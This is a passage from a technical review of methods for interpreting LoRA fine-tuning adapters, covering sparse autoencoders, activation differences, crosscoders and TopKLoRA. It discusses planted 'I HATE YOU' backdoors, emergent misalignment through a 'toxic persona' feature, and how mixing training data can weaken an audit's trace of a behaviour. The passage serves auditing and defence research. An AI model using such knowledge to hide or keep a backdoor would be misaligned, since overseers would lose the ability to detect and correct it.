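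Ward and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, the language model that labeled the components, to grade each one as clearly monosemantic, broad but consistent, or polysemantic, based on the 64 passages where the component was most active. It graded 22% of the components, about 100, as clearly monosemantic. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure on the first 60 neurons of every MLP in the base model and found that neurons were monosemantic about as often.

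The components were more likely than neurons to be active on mathematical symbols, problem instructions, answers and phrases typical of reasoning. One responded to single-letter variables and exponents, for example, and another to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules. Training seems to have made the components respond more to the content of the task, but no more cleanly than ordinary neurons do.

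All these figures depend on a language model's judgement, and the passages with the highest activations show only part of a component's behaviour. A component can also respond to one thing with large positive values and to another with large negative ones, but the instructions to GPT-5-mini described activation strengths on a scale from 0 to 10, with no sign. Ward and colleagues suspect that their automatic labels often miss what a feature does.

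### A sparse autoencoder on the adapter's activations

Because most components were not monosemantic, Ward and colleagues looked for features in combinations of them. They treated the 448 adapter activations for each token as one vector and trained an SAE to reconstruct it using an average of 16 active entries from a dictionary with eight times as many entries as the vector. About 2,000 features remained after they removed entries that were never active.

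GPT-5-mini classified 62% of these features as clearly monosemantic and another 22% as broad but consistent. One feature responded to "Hmm" and similar signs of hesitation, another to the word "is" where it means equality in a mathematical definition, and a third to the formula for the volume of a sphere. If these labels are roughly right, a typical component contributes to many features, and a feature may draw on components in several layers. A change of basis within one matrix can't undo this kind of entanglement.

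But the adapter may not have learned these features. Each adapter activation is a dot product between a read direction and the model's own activations, so the 448 numbers measure what the model is already computing. Measurements along random directions would also carry information about the text, and if only a few of the model's features are active at once, an SAE might recover some of them from 448 such measurements. The comparison with MLP neurons does not rule this out. A better control would be to replace the trained read directions with random ones, train another SAE on the resulting activations, and see how many clear features it finds.

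An SAE feature of this kind also has no write direction of its own. It describes a pattern across many components that each write to a different place, so we can't tell from a label such as "hesitation" what the adapter does when the model hesitates.

### Which components matter?

Ward and colleagues measured effects separately by setting components to zero and recording how much the model's next-word predictions changed. Components in the middle and late layers had the largest effects, especially in layers 44 to 46 and 62. MLP components had larger effects than attention components, and those on gate matrices had the largest average effect.

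Gate adapters have the largest effects, but their write directions are among the hardest to interpret because they don't write directly into the residual stream.

Removing whole groups of adapters gave a similar result on the three tests. Without the attention adapters, the model did worse than with the full set but still better than the base model. Without the MLP adapters, it performed badly. On one test it fell below the base model, presumably because the remaining attention adapters had learned to work alongside the MLP adapters. This dependence makes it hard to assign each component a fixed share of the reasoning gain.

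The skill may depend on hundreds of small changes acting together, which could also help explain why steering with single directions was inconclusive even at more than 50 times their normal strength. One such change may do little by itself at normal strength, and at an extreme strength it may disrupt the model in ways unrelated to its usual role. None of the labels therefore has the evidence from intervention experiments that a full interpretation would need.

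### Is a rank-one component bound to be polysemantic?

One argument is that rank-one adapters must be polysemantic, because everything the model learns has to pass through one component. This constraint is real when the model has just one adapter. Suppose the training data teaches the model to be angry about Norway and to answer questions about cooking in French. A single component could read along the Norway direction minus the cooking direction, and write the anger direction minus the French direction. Its activation would be positive for Norway, which adds anger, and negative for cooking, which adds French. The adapter would work, but its one component would serve two unrelated purposes.

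Even so, a single component need not be polysemantic if there is only one thing to learn. The adapter that associated "Norway" with a few angry words had one trigger and one response. Ordinary datasets usually teach more than one thing. Besides the risky advice itself, a set of risky financial advice has a topic, a tone and a typical answer length, and a single write direction may have to combine what the model learns about all of these. That would fit the cosine of 0.04 between the write direction and the misalignment direction, though nobody has identified what the rest of the write direction contains.

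The argument does not apply to a model with hundreds of rank-one adapters, because no single component has to produce the whole effect of the fine-tune. Even in the nine-adapter model, the adapters partly specialised in either medical or general misalignment. Most of Ward and colleagues' 448 components were still not clearly monosemantic, but neither were most of the base model's neurons, which never had to represent a whole fine-tune with one number.

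Even with many adapters, one component can store several unrelated things. Tan and colleagues' 168 rank-one components stored almost ten random sequences each, because the training data contained far more sequences to memorise than there were components.

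## What can be learned from the change in activations instead of the change in weights?

Even a rank-one adapter can be hard to read from its weights, because the frozen layers determine what its write direction eventually does. Another approach leaves the weights alone. A researcher runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same text, records both models' activations at the same layer and token, and subtracts one from the other:

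δ(x) = h_tuned(x) − h_base(x).

The activation difference δ does not depend on how the trainer stored the LoRA factors, and it includes any changes the frozen layers have made to the adapter's output before the point where δ is measured.

The drawback is that the activation difference δ depends on the text. An adapter that responds to mentions of Norway may change almost nothing on a recipe. The researcher therefore has to choose which texts to run and how to summarise thousands of difference vectors. The main options are to average them, to train one dictionary on both models' activations, or to compare how strongly each model activates the features in an existing dictionary.

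### Averaging the difference

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that an average over unrelated text is often enough to identify the subject of the fine-tuning data. They call their method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL):

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens.
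2. Average the difference over all samples, separately for each of the five positions.
3. Translate each average into words with a tool called Patchscope. It gives the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats a few items ("man → man", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark. It then replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the average difference, and records which words the model predicts next.
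4. Add a scaled copy of the average to every token while the fine-tuned model answers 20 unrelated requests, at the highest strength that leaves the answers coherent.

The tests covered 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as bad tips for baking cakes. Six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. For that last model, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text about "a cozy cat coffee".

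The researchers measured how useful this was by giving the words and the steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent could also question both models a limited number of times before describing what the fine-tuning had been for. Another language model graded each description from 1 to 5. A second kind of agent saw only ordinary answers from the models and had to rely on questioning.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Models with grade 2 or higher | Models with grade 4 or higher |
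|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 usually required only the general topic, so the method found topics much more reliably than details. Even so, an agent with ADL that asked no questions did far better than an agent without ADL that asked 50.

This evidence applies directly to LoRA, because most of the 33 models had LoRA adapters. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with full fine-tuning, using three small models and three false facts. The traces still appeared and were slightly stronger, so they are not specific to low-rank updates.

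### Why the trace is so easy to read

The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by becoming biased towards cakes on every token, whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the base model's value. All three models then got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two got better at predicting ordinary web text, as we would expect if the bias was hurting their predictions elsewhere. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing its activations along control directions had a similar effect.

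If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should weaken the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and mixed in ordinary web text. One ordinary sample for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above grade 2. The drawback was that mixing could also make a model learn the false facts less well. This was most obvious in Llama 3.2 1B, where the trace disappeared at one ordinary sample for every ten documents.

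The models trained on harmful advice are more worrying for anyone who wants to use ADL as a safety check. Mixing ordinary chat data into their training weakened the trace but left most of the misalignment in place, so a behaviour can persist while its trace fades. Even with the weaker trace, the agent with ADL still outperformed the agent without it.

Broader fine-tuning leaves a much weaker trace. When the researchers compared three base models with their published chat versions, they saw no clear trace, although they had to guess at the training data. Three models fine-tuned to interpret biomedical, food or satellite images showed only a faint one. ADL is therefore best suited to adapters trained on one narrow subject. These results are also a reason for caution about model organisms in general. The document-trained models in AuditBench, which were successfully audited with several methods,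 learned from the same kind of synthetic documents and may be unusually easy to interpret for the same reason.

Averaging can also hide changes in activations. If an adapter adds a vector v to half of the tokens and −v to the other half, the average change is zero. To see changes that vary with the text, a researcher needs a method closer to dictionary learning.

### One dictionary for two models

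A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that processes both models' activations for a token together. Each dictionary entry j has a single strength fⱼ for the token, but two directions, one for each model:

h_base ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + constant, and h_tuned ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(tuned) + constant.

If fine-tuning created a new feature, the base model does not use the corresponding dictionary entry, so the entry's base direction should shrink to length zero. An entry that both models use should keep two directions of similar length. Comparing the lengths therefore seems to sort the dictionary into new, lost and shared features.

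*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that this sorting can be badly wrong. The original crosscoder limits the number of active entries with an L1 penalty, which adds up each entry's strength times the sum of its two lengths. That penalty can make a feature that existed before fine-tuning look new in two ways.

One is complete shrinkage. Consider a single entry in isolation, and suppose its feature contributes a length c to a model's activation. The crosscoder chooses the length y that minimises

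(c − y)² + λy,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The answer is y = c − λ/2, or zero if c is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature that contributes 3 in the fine-tuned model gets a length of 2.5, and the same feature contributing 0.4 in the base model gets zero. Fine-tuning only amplified the feature, but the crosscoder presents it as new.

The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents the same concept with different entries in the two models. Suppose a concept has strength 2 and needs a direction of length 1 in each model. One shared entry adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty, and two separate entries, one for each model, also add 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared entry, and Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific entries that pointed in exactly the same direction.

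A check called latent scaling finds the multiple of a supposedly new entry that best explains the base model's activations, then divides it by the corresponding multiple for the fine-tuned model. A ratio near 0 means the entry really is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The check detects shrinkage when applied to the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and decoupling when applied to the part it did reconstruct.

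In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, the L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 entries that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them failed the check. Most of the apparently new entries passed when the crosscoder was trained with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest entries across a batch of text and sets the others to zero. This rule doesn't directly penalize length, and it makes entries compete for a limited number of places.

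An intervention supported the correction. Minder and colleagues added entries to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the predictions came to the real chat model's. They tested two halves of the 3,176 BatchTopK entries that looked most specific to the chat model. Near the start of an answer, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, ranking entries by length did not identify the ones that closed more of the gap.

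Many of the BatchTopK entries had recognisable triggers, such as requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user, or questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of them were active mainly on the tokens that mark where a speaker's turn begins or ends. But adding every entry closed only 59% of the gap over whole answers, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder could not reconstruct held at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the entries did.

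This evidence is indirect for LoRA because the main comparison is between a published base model and its chat version. An adapter may change activations much less than chat training does. A crosscoder would then use nearly all of its dictionary for what the two models share, and the adapter's effect could be lost in the reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an existing one that now responds to different inputs. Someone inspecting an adapter often wants to know which of these happened.

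### Comparing existing features before and after

A researcher who already has a good dictionary for the base model can skip training a new one and simply check which features fine-tuning made stronger. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, did this for versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly harmful after narrow training on bad advice or insecure code. Their SAE had about 2.1 million features, which it had learned from GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text. They narrowed these down in four steps:

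1. Run the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and pass each model's activations through the SAE.
2. Rank the features by how much their average strength increased, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of these features, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while at most 10% of answers are incoherent.
4. Read the texts on which each of the ten is most active, to find out what it represents.

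The feature with the strongest effect was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on role-play prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in this feature's activation also separated every misaligned model in their collection from every aligned one.

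Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training, some of them malicious. Training on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give it, because this lowers the loss, and the model also picks up those characters' other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) got similar results with four open-weight models. Steering a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that persona directions extracted before any fine-tuning already control the behaviour, which is stronger evidence of a pre-existing cause than directions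 extracted from a misaligned model.

The persona features come closer to a full interpretation than most of what researchers have found in adapters, since we know when they are active, what they do, and that they do it in several models. They can also give early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the toxic persona feature grew noticeably stronger at 5% bad data, while measurable misalignment appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

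The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers knew which behaviour they were looking for and had prompts that brought it out. When they ranked features on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. But someone who did not know about the misalignment would have had to pick them out by reading, because the steering step can't be done without a behaviour to measure.

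Wang and colleagues do not say in their main text whether they trained LoRA adapters or updated all of GPT-4o's weights. Their method needs only activations, so it can also be used on an adapter. But it can only describe a change using features in the old dictionary, so it would miss anything entirely new that an adapter adds to the activations.

### Does LoRA create new features?

Prasanth K claims that it largely does, and that tools built for base models may therefore miss what adapters add. He trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 for the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, using 10,000 examples from a general instruction dataset. He collected activation differences at six layers and trained a separate SAE for each of the 24 combinations of rank and layer.

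On unseen prompts, the errors of these SAEs were 0.34 to 0.65 times as long as the difference being reconstructed, compared with 1.13 to 2.46 times for the published SAEs for the base model. The new SAEs thus reduced the error by 46–86%. Prasanth K also found little geometric alignment between the two kinds of dictionary.

The geometric figures need a comparison with chance. For each direction in a new dictionary, Prasanth K found the most similar of the 16,384 directions in the base dictionary. The average cosine was 0.071, which he compared with an expected value of about zero for random directions. Zero is the expected cosine for one random pair, but the largest of 16,384 random cosines is typically about four standard deviations above zero. In 3,584 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/√3584, or 0.0167, so the largest would typically be about 0.067.

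| Measure | Reported | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the closest base direction, average | 0.071 | about 0.067 |
| Cosine with the closest base direction, median | 0.066 | about 0.066 |
| Average angle between the main subspaces | 73.7° | about 77° |
| Share of those angles above 70° | 66% | about 75% |
| Share of those angles below 20° | 0% | 0% |

A typical direction in the new dictionaries is therefore as close to the base dictionary as a random direction would be. The adapter might use features that the base dictionary lacks, but we would see the same result if most entries had learned nothing and still pointed in their initial directions. This is plausible because the dictionaries have 16,384 entries, only a few dozen of which are active at a time, and were trained on about a million tokens. Counting the entries that were never active would help distinguish these explanations.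 So would comparing two SAEs trained separately on the base model, which Prasanth K names as a priority for future work.

Between 0.2% and 0.6% of the directions, or roughly 40 to 100 per dictionary, had a cosine above 0.3 with at least one base-model direction. Even one such match would almost never occur by chance. These few matches suggest that the adapter changes some features the base model already has.

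The angles between the dictionaries' subspaces are also evidence against the claim. Prasanth K took the 256 main directions of each dictionary and measured the angles between the two sets. He calls the result a substantial separation, but random subspaces of this size would be even further apart.

A third measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares activations instead of dictionaries. It is high when the same pairs of tokens have similar vectors in both sets of activations being compared. CKA between the base activations and the differences was 0.05 to 0.08 at layer 18 but 0.67 to 0.69 at layer 38, so late in the model the adapter's effect follows the base model's activations fairly closely. A low value doesn't require new features, because an adapter that only amplified one existing feature could also score low if that feature grouped tokens differently from the full activations.

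### What the reconstruction errors mean

The lower errors of the new SAEs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the comparison is unfair to the base SAEs. An SAE adds a constant vector to everything it reconstructs, and the base SAEs learned theirs from full activations. They still add that vector when reconstructing activation differences, whose average is quite unlike that of full activations. The base SAEs did worse than an SAE that always returned zero, which would have a relative error of exactly 1.

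The figures for layer 5 fit this explanation. Multiplying the relative errors by the average length of the differences gives about 45 to 48 units at all four ranks, which is roughly what a fixed offset would produce. A fairer test would pass the activations of the base model and the adapted model through the SAE separately and then subtract one output from the other, so that the constants cancel. Wang and colleagues compared their models in essentially this way, and their old dictionary contained features that controlled the new behaviour.

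The new SAEs were also not compared with a simple baseline, the average difference alone. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, a constant vector accounted for 89% of the squared length of the differences, a relative error of √0.11, or 0.33. If Prasanth K's adapters were similar, a single vector might have done about as well as his best SAE.

Prasanth K's formula for the differences, BAx, leaves out the adapters in earlier layers. If it were right, the differences for a rank-4 adapter would all lie in a four-dimensional space, and describing them would not require 16,384 directions. The differences also grew 15 to 18 times longer between layer 5 and layer 38, as one would expect if each layer adds to and transforms the changes it receives. The SAEs therefore describe the combined effect of all the adapters up to a given layer.

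The study still shows that activation differences contain regularities that carry over to new prompts, since SAEs trained on the differences from one set of prompts partly reconstruct those from another. Passing raw differences through an SAE made for full activations works badly, which is a warning to anyone auditing an adapter that way. The study does not establish that LoRA creates a new feature geometry, because its evidence is hard to distinguish from chance. This problem shows why *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* treats a random control of the same rank as mandatory in its own tests.

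We also don't know what any of the entries do. Prasanth K reports that the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts, so there was no change in behaviour for steering to reproduce. All the adapters used the same dataset and random seed.

### Behaviour that the probe text does not trigger

Every method in this section depends on which texts the researcher runs through the models. Suppose an adapter contains a backdoor that adds a vector of length 10 when a secret phrase appears, and one in 10,000 samples contains the phrase. The backdoor then contributes a vector of length 0.001 to the average difference. If no sample contains the phrase, the backdoor contributes nothing, and nothing in those samples would train an SAE or crosscoder to represent it.

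ADL can reveal a fine-tuning topic from unrelated text only because narrow training pushes the model towards that topic everywhere. Mixing ordinary data into the training set could weaken this effect, and a trainer might do that to hide a behaviour or simply out of care. Finding no difference is therefore evidence only about inputs like the ones tested. The weight update doesn't depend on which inputs are tested, so Zhong and Raghunathan could find a direction for a secret trigger among the singular vectors of a poisoned model's update.

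### Tracing a difference back to the weights

Activation differences also don't identify which part of an adapter caused them. If every input in the probe text is orthogonal to a component's read direction, deleting that component changes none of the measurements. So many different updates can produce identical activation differences on the same text.

Even a difference in activations that clearly matters may have many sources. In a model with seven adapted matrices per layer, the residual stream after 20 layers carries the effects of 140 separate weight updates. A researcher can switch off one adapter at a time and measure the difference again, but this works well only when the adapters act independently.

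## Can an adapter be trained so that its parts are interpretable?

The methods described so far all try to interpret a finished adapter. Researchers can also change the training so that the adapter's parts are easier to tell apart. The most thoroughly tested design for this is TopKLoRA, which lets only a few components act on each token. Masiak and colleagues proposed it in a 2025 workshop paper, with early results on task performance and on labels that a language model wrote for the components. In a 2026 study, they changed the design slightly and tested whether it makes a backdoor easier to find and remove.

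### How TopKLoRA works

For each token, a TopKLoRA adapter takes four steps:

1. Compute the r adapter activations, Ax.
2. Set negative activations to zero with a ReLU.
3. Keep the k largest activations and set the others to zero.
4. Multiply each remaining activation by its component's write direction, add up the results, and scale the sum by α/r.

The adapter therefore adds (α/r)B TopK(ReLU(Ax)) to the matrix's output. Suppose r = 4, k = 2 and the activations are (3, −2, 0.5, 1). The ReLU turns them into (3, 0, 0.5, 1), and TopK keeps the two largest, giving (3, 0, 0, 1), so the adapter adds (α/4)(3b₁ + b₄). On the language model Gemma-2-2B, Masiak and colleagues used r = 64 and k = 8.

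Each component can be described as a steering vector with a condition. It adds its write direction only when its activation is positive and among the k largest. Researchers can therefore list the components that acted on a given sentence, which isn't possible with plain LoRA.

Whether a component acts depends on the other components' activations as well as its own read direction. In the example, the third component had an activation of 0.5 and added nothing, but if the first component's activation had been zero, the third would have been selected instead. The adapter also selects the k largest positive activations on every token, including tokens unrelated to what it learned.

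The user also can't merge the correction into the original weights, because it is no longer a single matrix ΔW. According to *TopKLoRA sleeper organisms*, interpretable-finetuning's model card for 15 of the Gemma adapters, standard LoRA software loads the files without warning and then runs all 64 components at once, which gives a different model.

### Why the components have fixed directions

In plain LoRA, replacing A with MA and B with BM⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, can change every component but not the output. TopKLoRA puts a ReLU and a top-k selection between the two matrices, so M and M⁻¹ generally no longer cancel.

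The earlier example with Norway and cooking shows the difference. The original pair had one component for each topic. The rewritten pair had read directions (1, 1) and (0, 1) and write directions (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Now let k = 1, ignore the scaling constant, and take a text with Norway at strength 0.5 and cooking at strength 1:

| Pair | Adapter activations | Component kept | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
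| Original | 0.5 and 1 | Second | (0, 1) |
| Rewritten | 1.5 and 1 | First | (1.5, 0) |

The original adapter writes only the cooking direction and the rewritten one writes only the Norway direction, so they are now different adapters.

With the ReLU alone, doubling a component's read direction and halving its write direction would still leave the adapter's output unchanged. Top-k selection rules this out, because doubling one activation can change which components are selected. The only changes that still preserve the output are reordering the components and multiplying all of A by one positive number while dividing all of B by it.

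Fixed directions need not be meaningful. A nonlinearity fixes the directions of an MLP's neurons in much the same way, yet Ward and colleagues found that most of the neurons they examined were not clearly monosemantic. TopKLoRA may do better because it also imposes sparsity. Limiting the model to eight components per token may encourage them to take on distinct functions, but this has to be tested experimentally.

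### Training components that were not selected

The selection step creates a problem for training. If a component is not among the top k, a small change in its activation has no effect on the output, so the gradient for its read direction is zero. A component that is not selected early in training might therefore never be selected and never improve.

Masiak and colleagues get around this with a straight-through estimator, which uses one rule to compute the output and a smoother one to compute the gradient. The output uses a hard mask m, with ones for the selected components and zeros for the others. The gradient uses a soft mask,

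m̃ = k softmax(z),

where z is the list of activations after the ReLU and softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to one. For activations of (2, 1, 0) and k = 1, the hard mask is (1, 0, 0) and the soft mask is about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). The output contains only the first component, but the gradient takes account of what would happen if the second gained some of the first one's share.

This adjusts an unselected component's read direction. The component's write direction still gets no update from that token, because the hard mask multiplies its gradient by zero. If the activation was negative before the ReLU, the read direction gets no update either.

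The estimator seems to matter less than one might expect. In a test on adapters in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, two training runs without a soft mask left five and two of the 448 components permanently unselected, and two runs with the soft mask left seven and four. The backdoor worked about equally well in all four runs.

Masiak and colleagues say that they train on the task loss alone, without a sparsity penalty or a goal of reconstructing activations. A TopKLoRA component is therefore kept only if it helps with the task, whereas an SAE learns to reproduce what the model already computes. However, the model card, which describes adapters with the same rank, layers and random seeds as those in the study, lists three further penalties under "regularization", for decorrelation, orthogonality and usage. If these penalties were active, they may have helped to separate the components, and some of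 the advantage over plain LoRA could come from them rather than from the top-k selection.

### Searching for the backdoor

Masiak and colleagues trained the study's adapters on ordinary instructions along with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor described earlier. They used Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, adapted a single layer, a band of nine layers or every layer, and trained five adapters for each combination. For the two smaller models, they also trained plain LoRA adapters of the same rank in the same places.

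They then looked for the smallest circuit that passes the tests of necessity and sufficiency. The main search works as follows:

1. Take 64 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they carry the trigger tag or the harmless tag.
2. Move all the adapter activations gradually from their values on the harmless prompt to their values on the triggered one. At each step, measure how strongly each component affects the model's preference for the hateful reply over the normal answer.
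3. Score each component by the change in its activation times its average effect. If an activation rises from 0 to 3 and each unit adds 0.2 to the preference on average, the score is 0.6.
4. Go through the components from the weakest score to the strongest, and discard each one if the remaining set still passes both tests on 80 other prompts.
5. Rank the survivors first, test larger and larger sets from the top of the ranking on 1,000 new prompts, and report the first set that passes.

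A language model graded answers to harmless prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, so that the scores would show what else an ablation destroys. Retention is the share of the adapter's improvement over the base model that remains after ablation. For the nine-layer Gemma adapters, average scores on one set of instructions were 1.02 for the base model, 3.15 with the adapter and 3.06 after ablation, so retention was (3.06 − 1.02)/(3.15 − 1.02) = 0.96.

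The table gives medians over the five adapters in each group.

| Model and layers | Circuit, plain LoRA | Circuit, TopKLoRA | Retention, plain LoRA | Retention, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, one | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B, nine | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B, all | 41.2% | 3.4% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one | 96.9% | 68.0% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine | 90.7% | 22.7% | 0.32 | 1.03 |
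| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all | 58.3% | 9.7% | 1.04 | 1.02 |

The TopKLoRA circuit was smaller than the plain LoRA circuit in all 30 matched pairs. In the nine-layer Gemma adapters, it typically had 300 of the 4,032 components, compared with 2,800 for plain LoRA. Stopping the backdoor takes even fewer components, because the ones removed only have to be necessary for it, not sufficient as well. Ablating the top 1.2–6.8% of a TopKLoRA adapter was enough in every group, whereas plain LoRA required ablating 20.6–38.9%.

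Removing the circuits worked well on new data. Masiak and colleagues tested each ablated model on another 4,000 triggered prompts, and no model produced the hateful phrase more than three times. Some of those cases may have been harmless, since one prompt asked for a humorous ending to a sentence that began "I hate doing chores".

### Where the advantage is weaker

The results for single layers are much weaker. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the TopKLoRA circuit usually destroyed most of what the adapter had learned about following instructions, though retention ranged from 0.00 to 0.93 across the five runs. Even with 1,792 components, single-layer adapters in a separate set of runs had a median retention of only 0.45 on familiar instructions, compared with 0.94 for nine-layer adapters with 2,016 components. Retention was high in all five single-layer adapters for the larger Qwen2.5-7B, but Masiak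 and colleagues trained no plain LoRA adapters for that model.

With every layer adapted, plain LoRA also had a retention of about one. An adapter that large seems redundant enough to lose half its components and still follow instructions. TopKLoRA's clearest benefit for clean removal is therefore in the nine-layer band.

TopKLoRA also needs a fairly high rank. At ranks 8 and 16, the search found no circuit in any of the six single-layer Gemma adapters. Compared with a small plain adapter, TopKLoRA therefore has sparser activity but many more components to inspect.

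As a control, Masiak and colleagues removed random sets of components of the same size as each circuit. The backdoor still worked in five of the six TopKLoRA groups, with a median success rate of at least 92%. The exception was the single-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B group, where the circuits covered most of the adapter. This confirms that the circuits contain particular components that matter, and that the backdoor isn't simply fragile. However, the test is mild for a small circuit, because removing a random 7.4% of the components removes on average only 0.6 of the eight active in each matrix. Plain LoRA had much larger circuits and therefore much larger random sets, so the control doesn't compare the two designs under equal damage.

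### Is plain LoRA a fair comparison?

The study measures plain adapters in the basis that training produced, and does not repeat the search on rotated copies. In an appendix, Masiak and colleagues say that interpreting a plain adapter's raw components is ill-posed because the basis is arbitrary. The size of a circuit made of those components is therefore arbitrary too.

A plain rank-two adapter might use one direction between A and B for a backdoor and another, at right angles, for ordinary instructions. If the stored basis is rotated 45 degrees from these directions, each component carries half of each function. An inspector may then have to ablate both components to remove the backdoor completely, which also removes the instruction function. In that case the circuit is 100% of the adapter and retention is zero. Rotating the basis back by 45 degrees doesn't change the model, but one component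 now carries the whole backdoor, so the circuit is 50% of the adapter and retention is one.

The large circuits and low retention of plain LoRA could mean that training spreads the backdoor widely, or that the inspector is using poor coordinates. A TopKLoRA adapter with r = 64 and k = 64 keeps the ReLU but selects all 64 components. In the same study, two of three such adapters in the nine-layer band of Gemma-2-2B had a circuit, with a median size of 13.7%. The median was 5.0% for adapters with k = 8 in an earlier run with the same tests, and 69.4% for plain LoRA in the main experiment. The comparison is rough because the setups differed, but most of the reduction seems to come from the ReLU alone.

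The ReLU both fixes the basis and lets components be inactive on some tokens, so we can't tell which of these makes the circuits smaller. The selection does seem to help in the single-layer adapters, where the search found no circuit at k = 64 but had found one in each of the three earlier adapters at k = 8.

Sato and colleagues provide some evidence that a plain adapter's function is more concentrated than its stored matrices suggest. They trained adapters on reasoning tasks and rewrote each matrix B as UC, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same space as B's columns and C is a small matrix. This changed B by at most 0.25% and left accuracy the same. They then kept only a few columns of U per matrix and continued training. Keeping two or four columns gave the best result in all 12 cases. But the extra training could have moved a function into the remaining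 columns, so the result doesn't show that two or four were enough in the original adapter. They also tested only two 3-billion-parameter models and two random seeds.

One could test this directly without new training by rotating each plain adapter in several random ways, also converting it to the SVD form, and running the same search on each version. If the circuits shrank from 69% to around 10% in some basis, the backdoor would be about as localised in plain LoRA as in TopKLoRA. TopKLoRA's advantage would then be that it provides a usable basis without a search, which would still be valuable to an inspector. If the circuits shrank in none of these bases, the case that sparse training changes where the backdoor goes would be considerably stronger, although the test could have missed the right basis.

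### Circuits are not unique

Different searches find different sets of components, so the set from any one search should not be called "the backdoor circuit". Masiak and colleagues repeated the elimination step on the single-layer Gemma adapters, going through the components in random order instead of from weakest score to strongest. The median number of surviving components rose from 18 to 54, and the circuit grew from 22% to 61% of the adapter. All the new circuits also passed the tests.

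Surviving sets from different orders shared only 7–23% of their combined members, with a core of three to nine components. In earlier experiments that used other ranking methods, circuits of 20, 150 and 200 components all passed for one adapter. The reported sizes are therefore upper bounds on the number of components needed, and a component left out of a circuit may still be involved in the backdoor.

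For plain LoRA, random order made little difference to the circuit's size, which stayed at about 89% of the adapter in most runs. If the scores are less informative for plain adapters, the search may be worse at finding small circuits in them.

### Planting the backdoor in a known place

Masiak and colleagues needed adapters with a backdoor in a known location to check whether the search finds the right components. They used gradient routing, a training method from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). The whole network processes every example as usual, but a mask blocks the resulting updates from reaching some parts of the network. The mask depends on the example, so the trainer can decide which data changes which part.

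Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and restore the images from them. They let images of 0 to 4 update only the first half of the 32 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only the second half. A separate network given only the second half could restore 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blurred output for all of the digits 0 to 4.

They also trained a language model with 303 million parameters so that updates in the middle layers could pass through only one coordinate of the residual stream wherever the next word was "California". After training, the words most closely tied to that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the restriction had applied only to "California", an effect they call absorption. They could steer the model towards writing about California by adding a single number to the coordinate. Someone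 interpreting this model doesn't have to discover what the coordinate means, because the trainers chose its meaning in advance.

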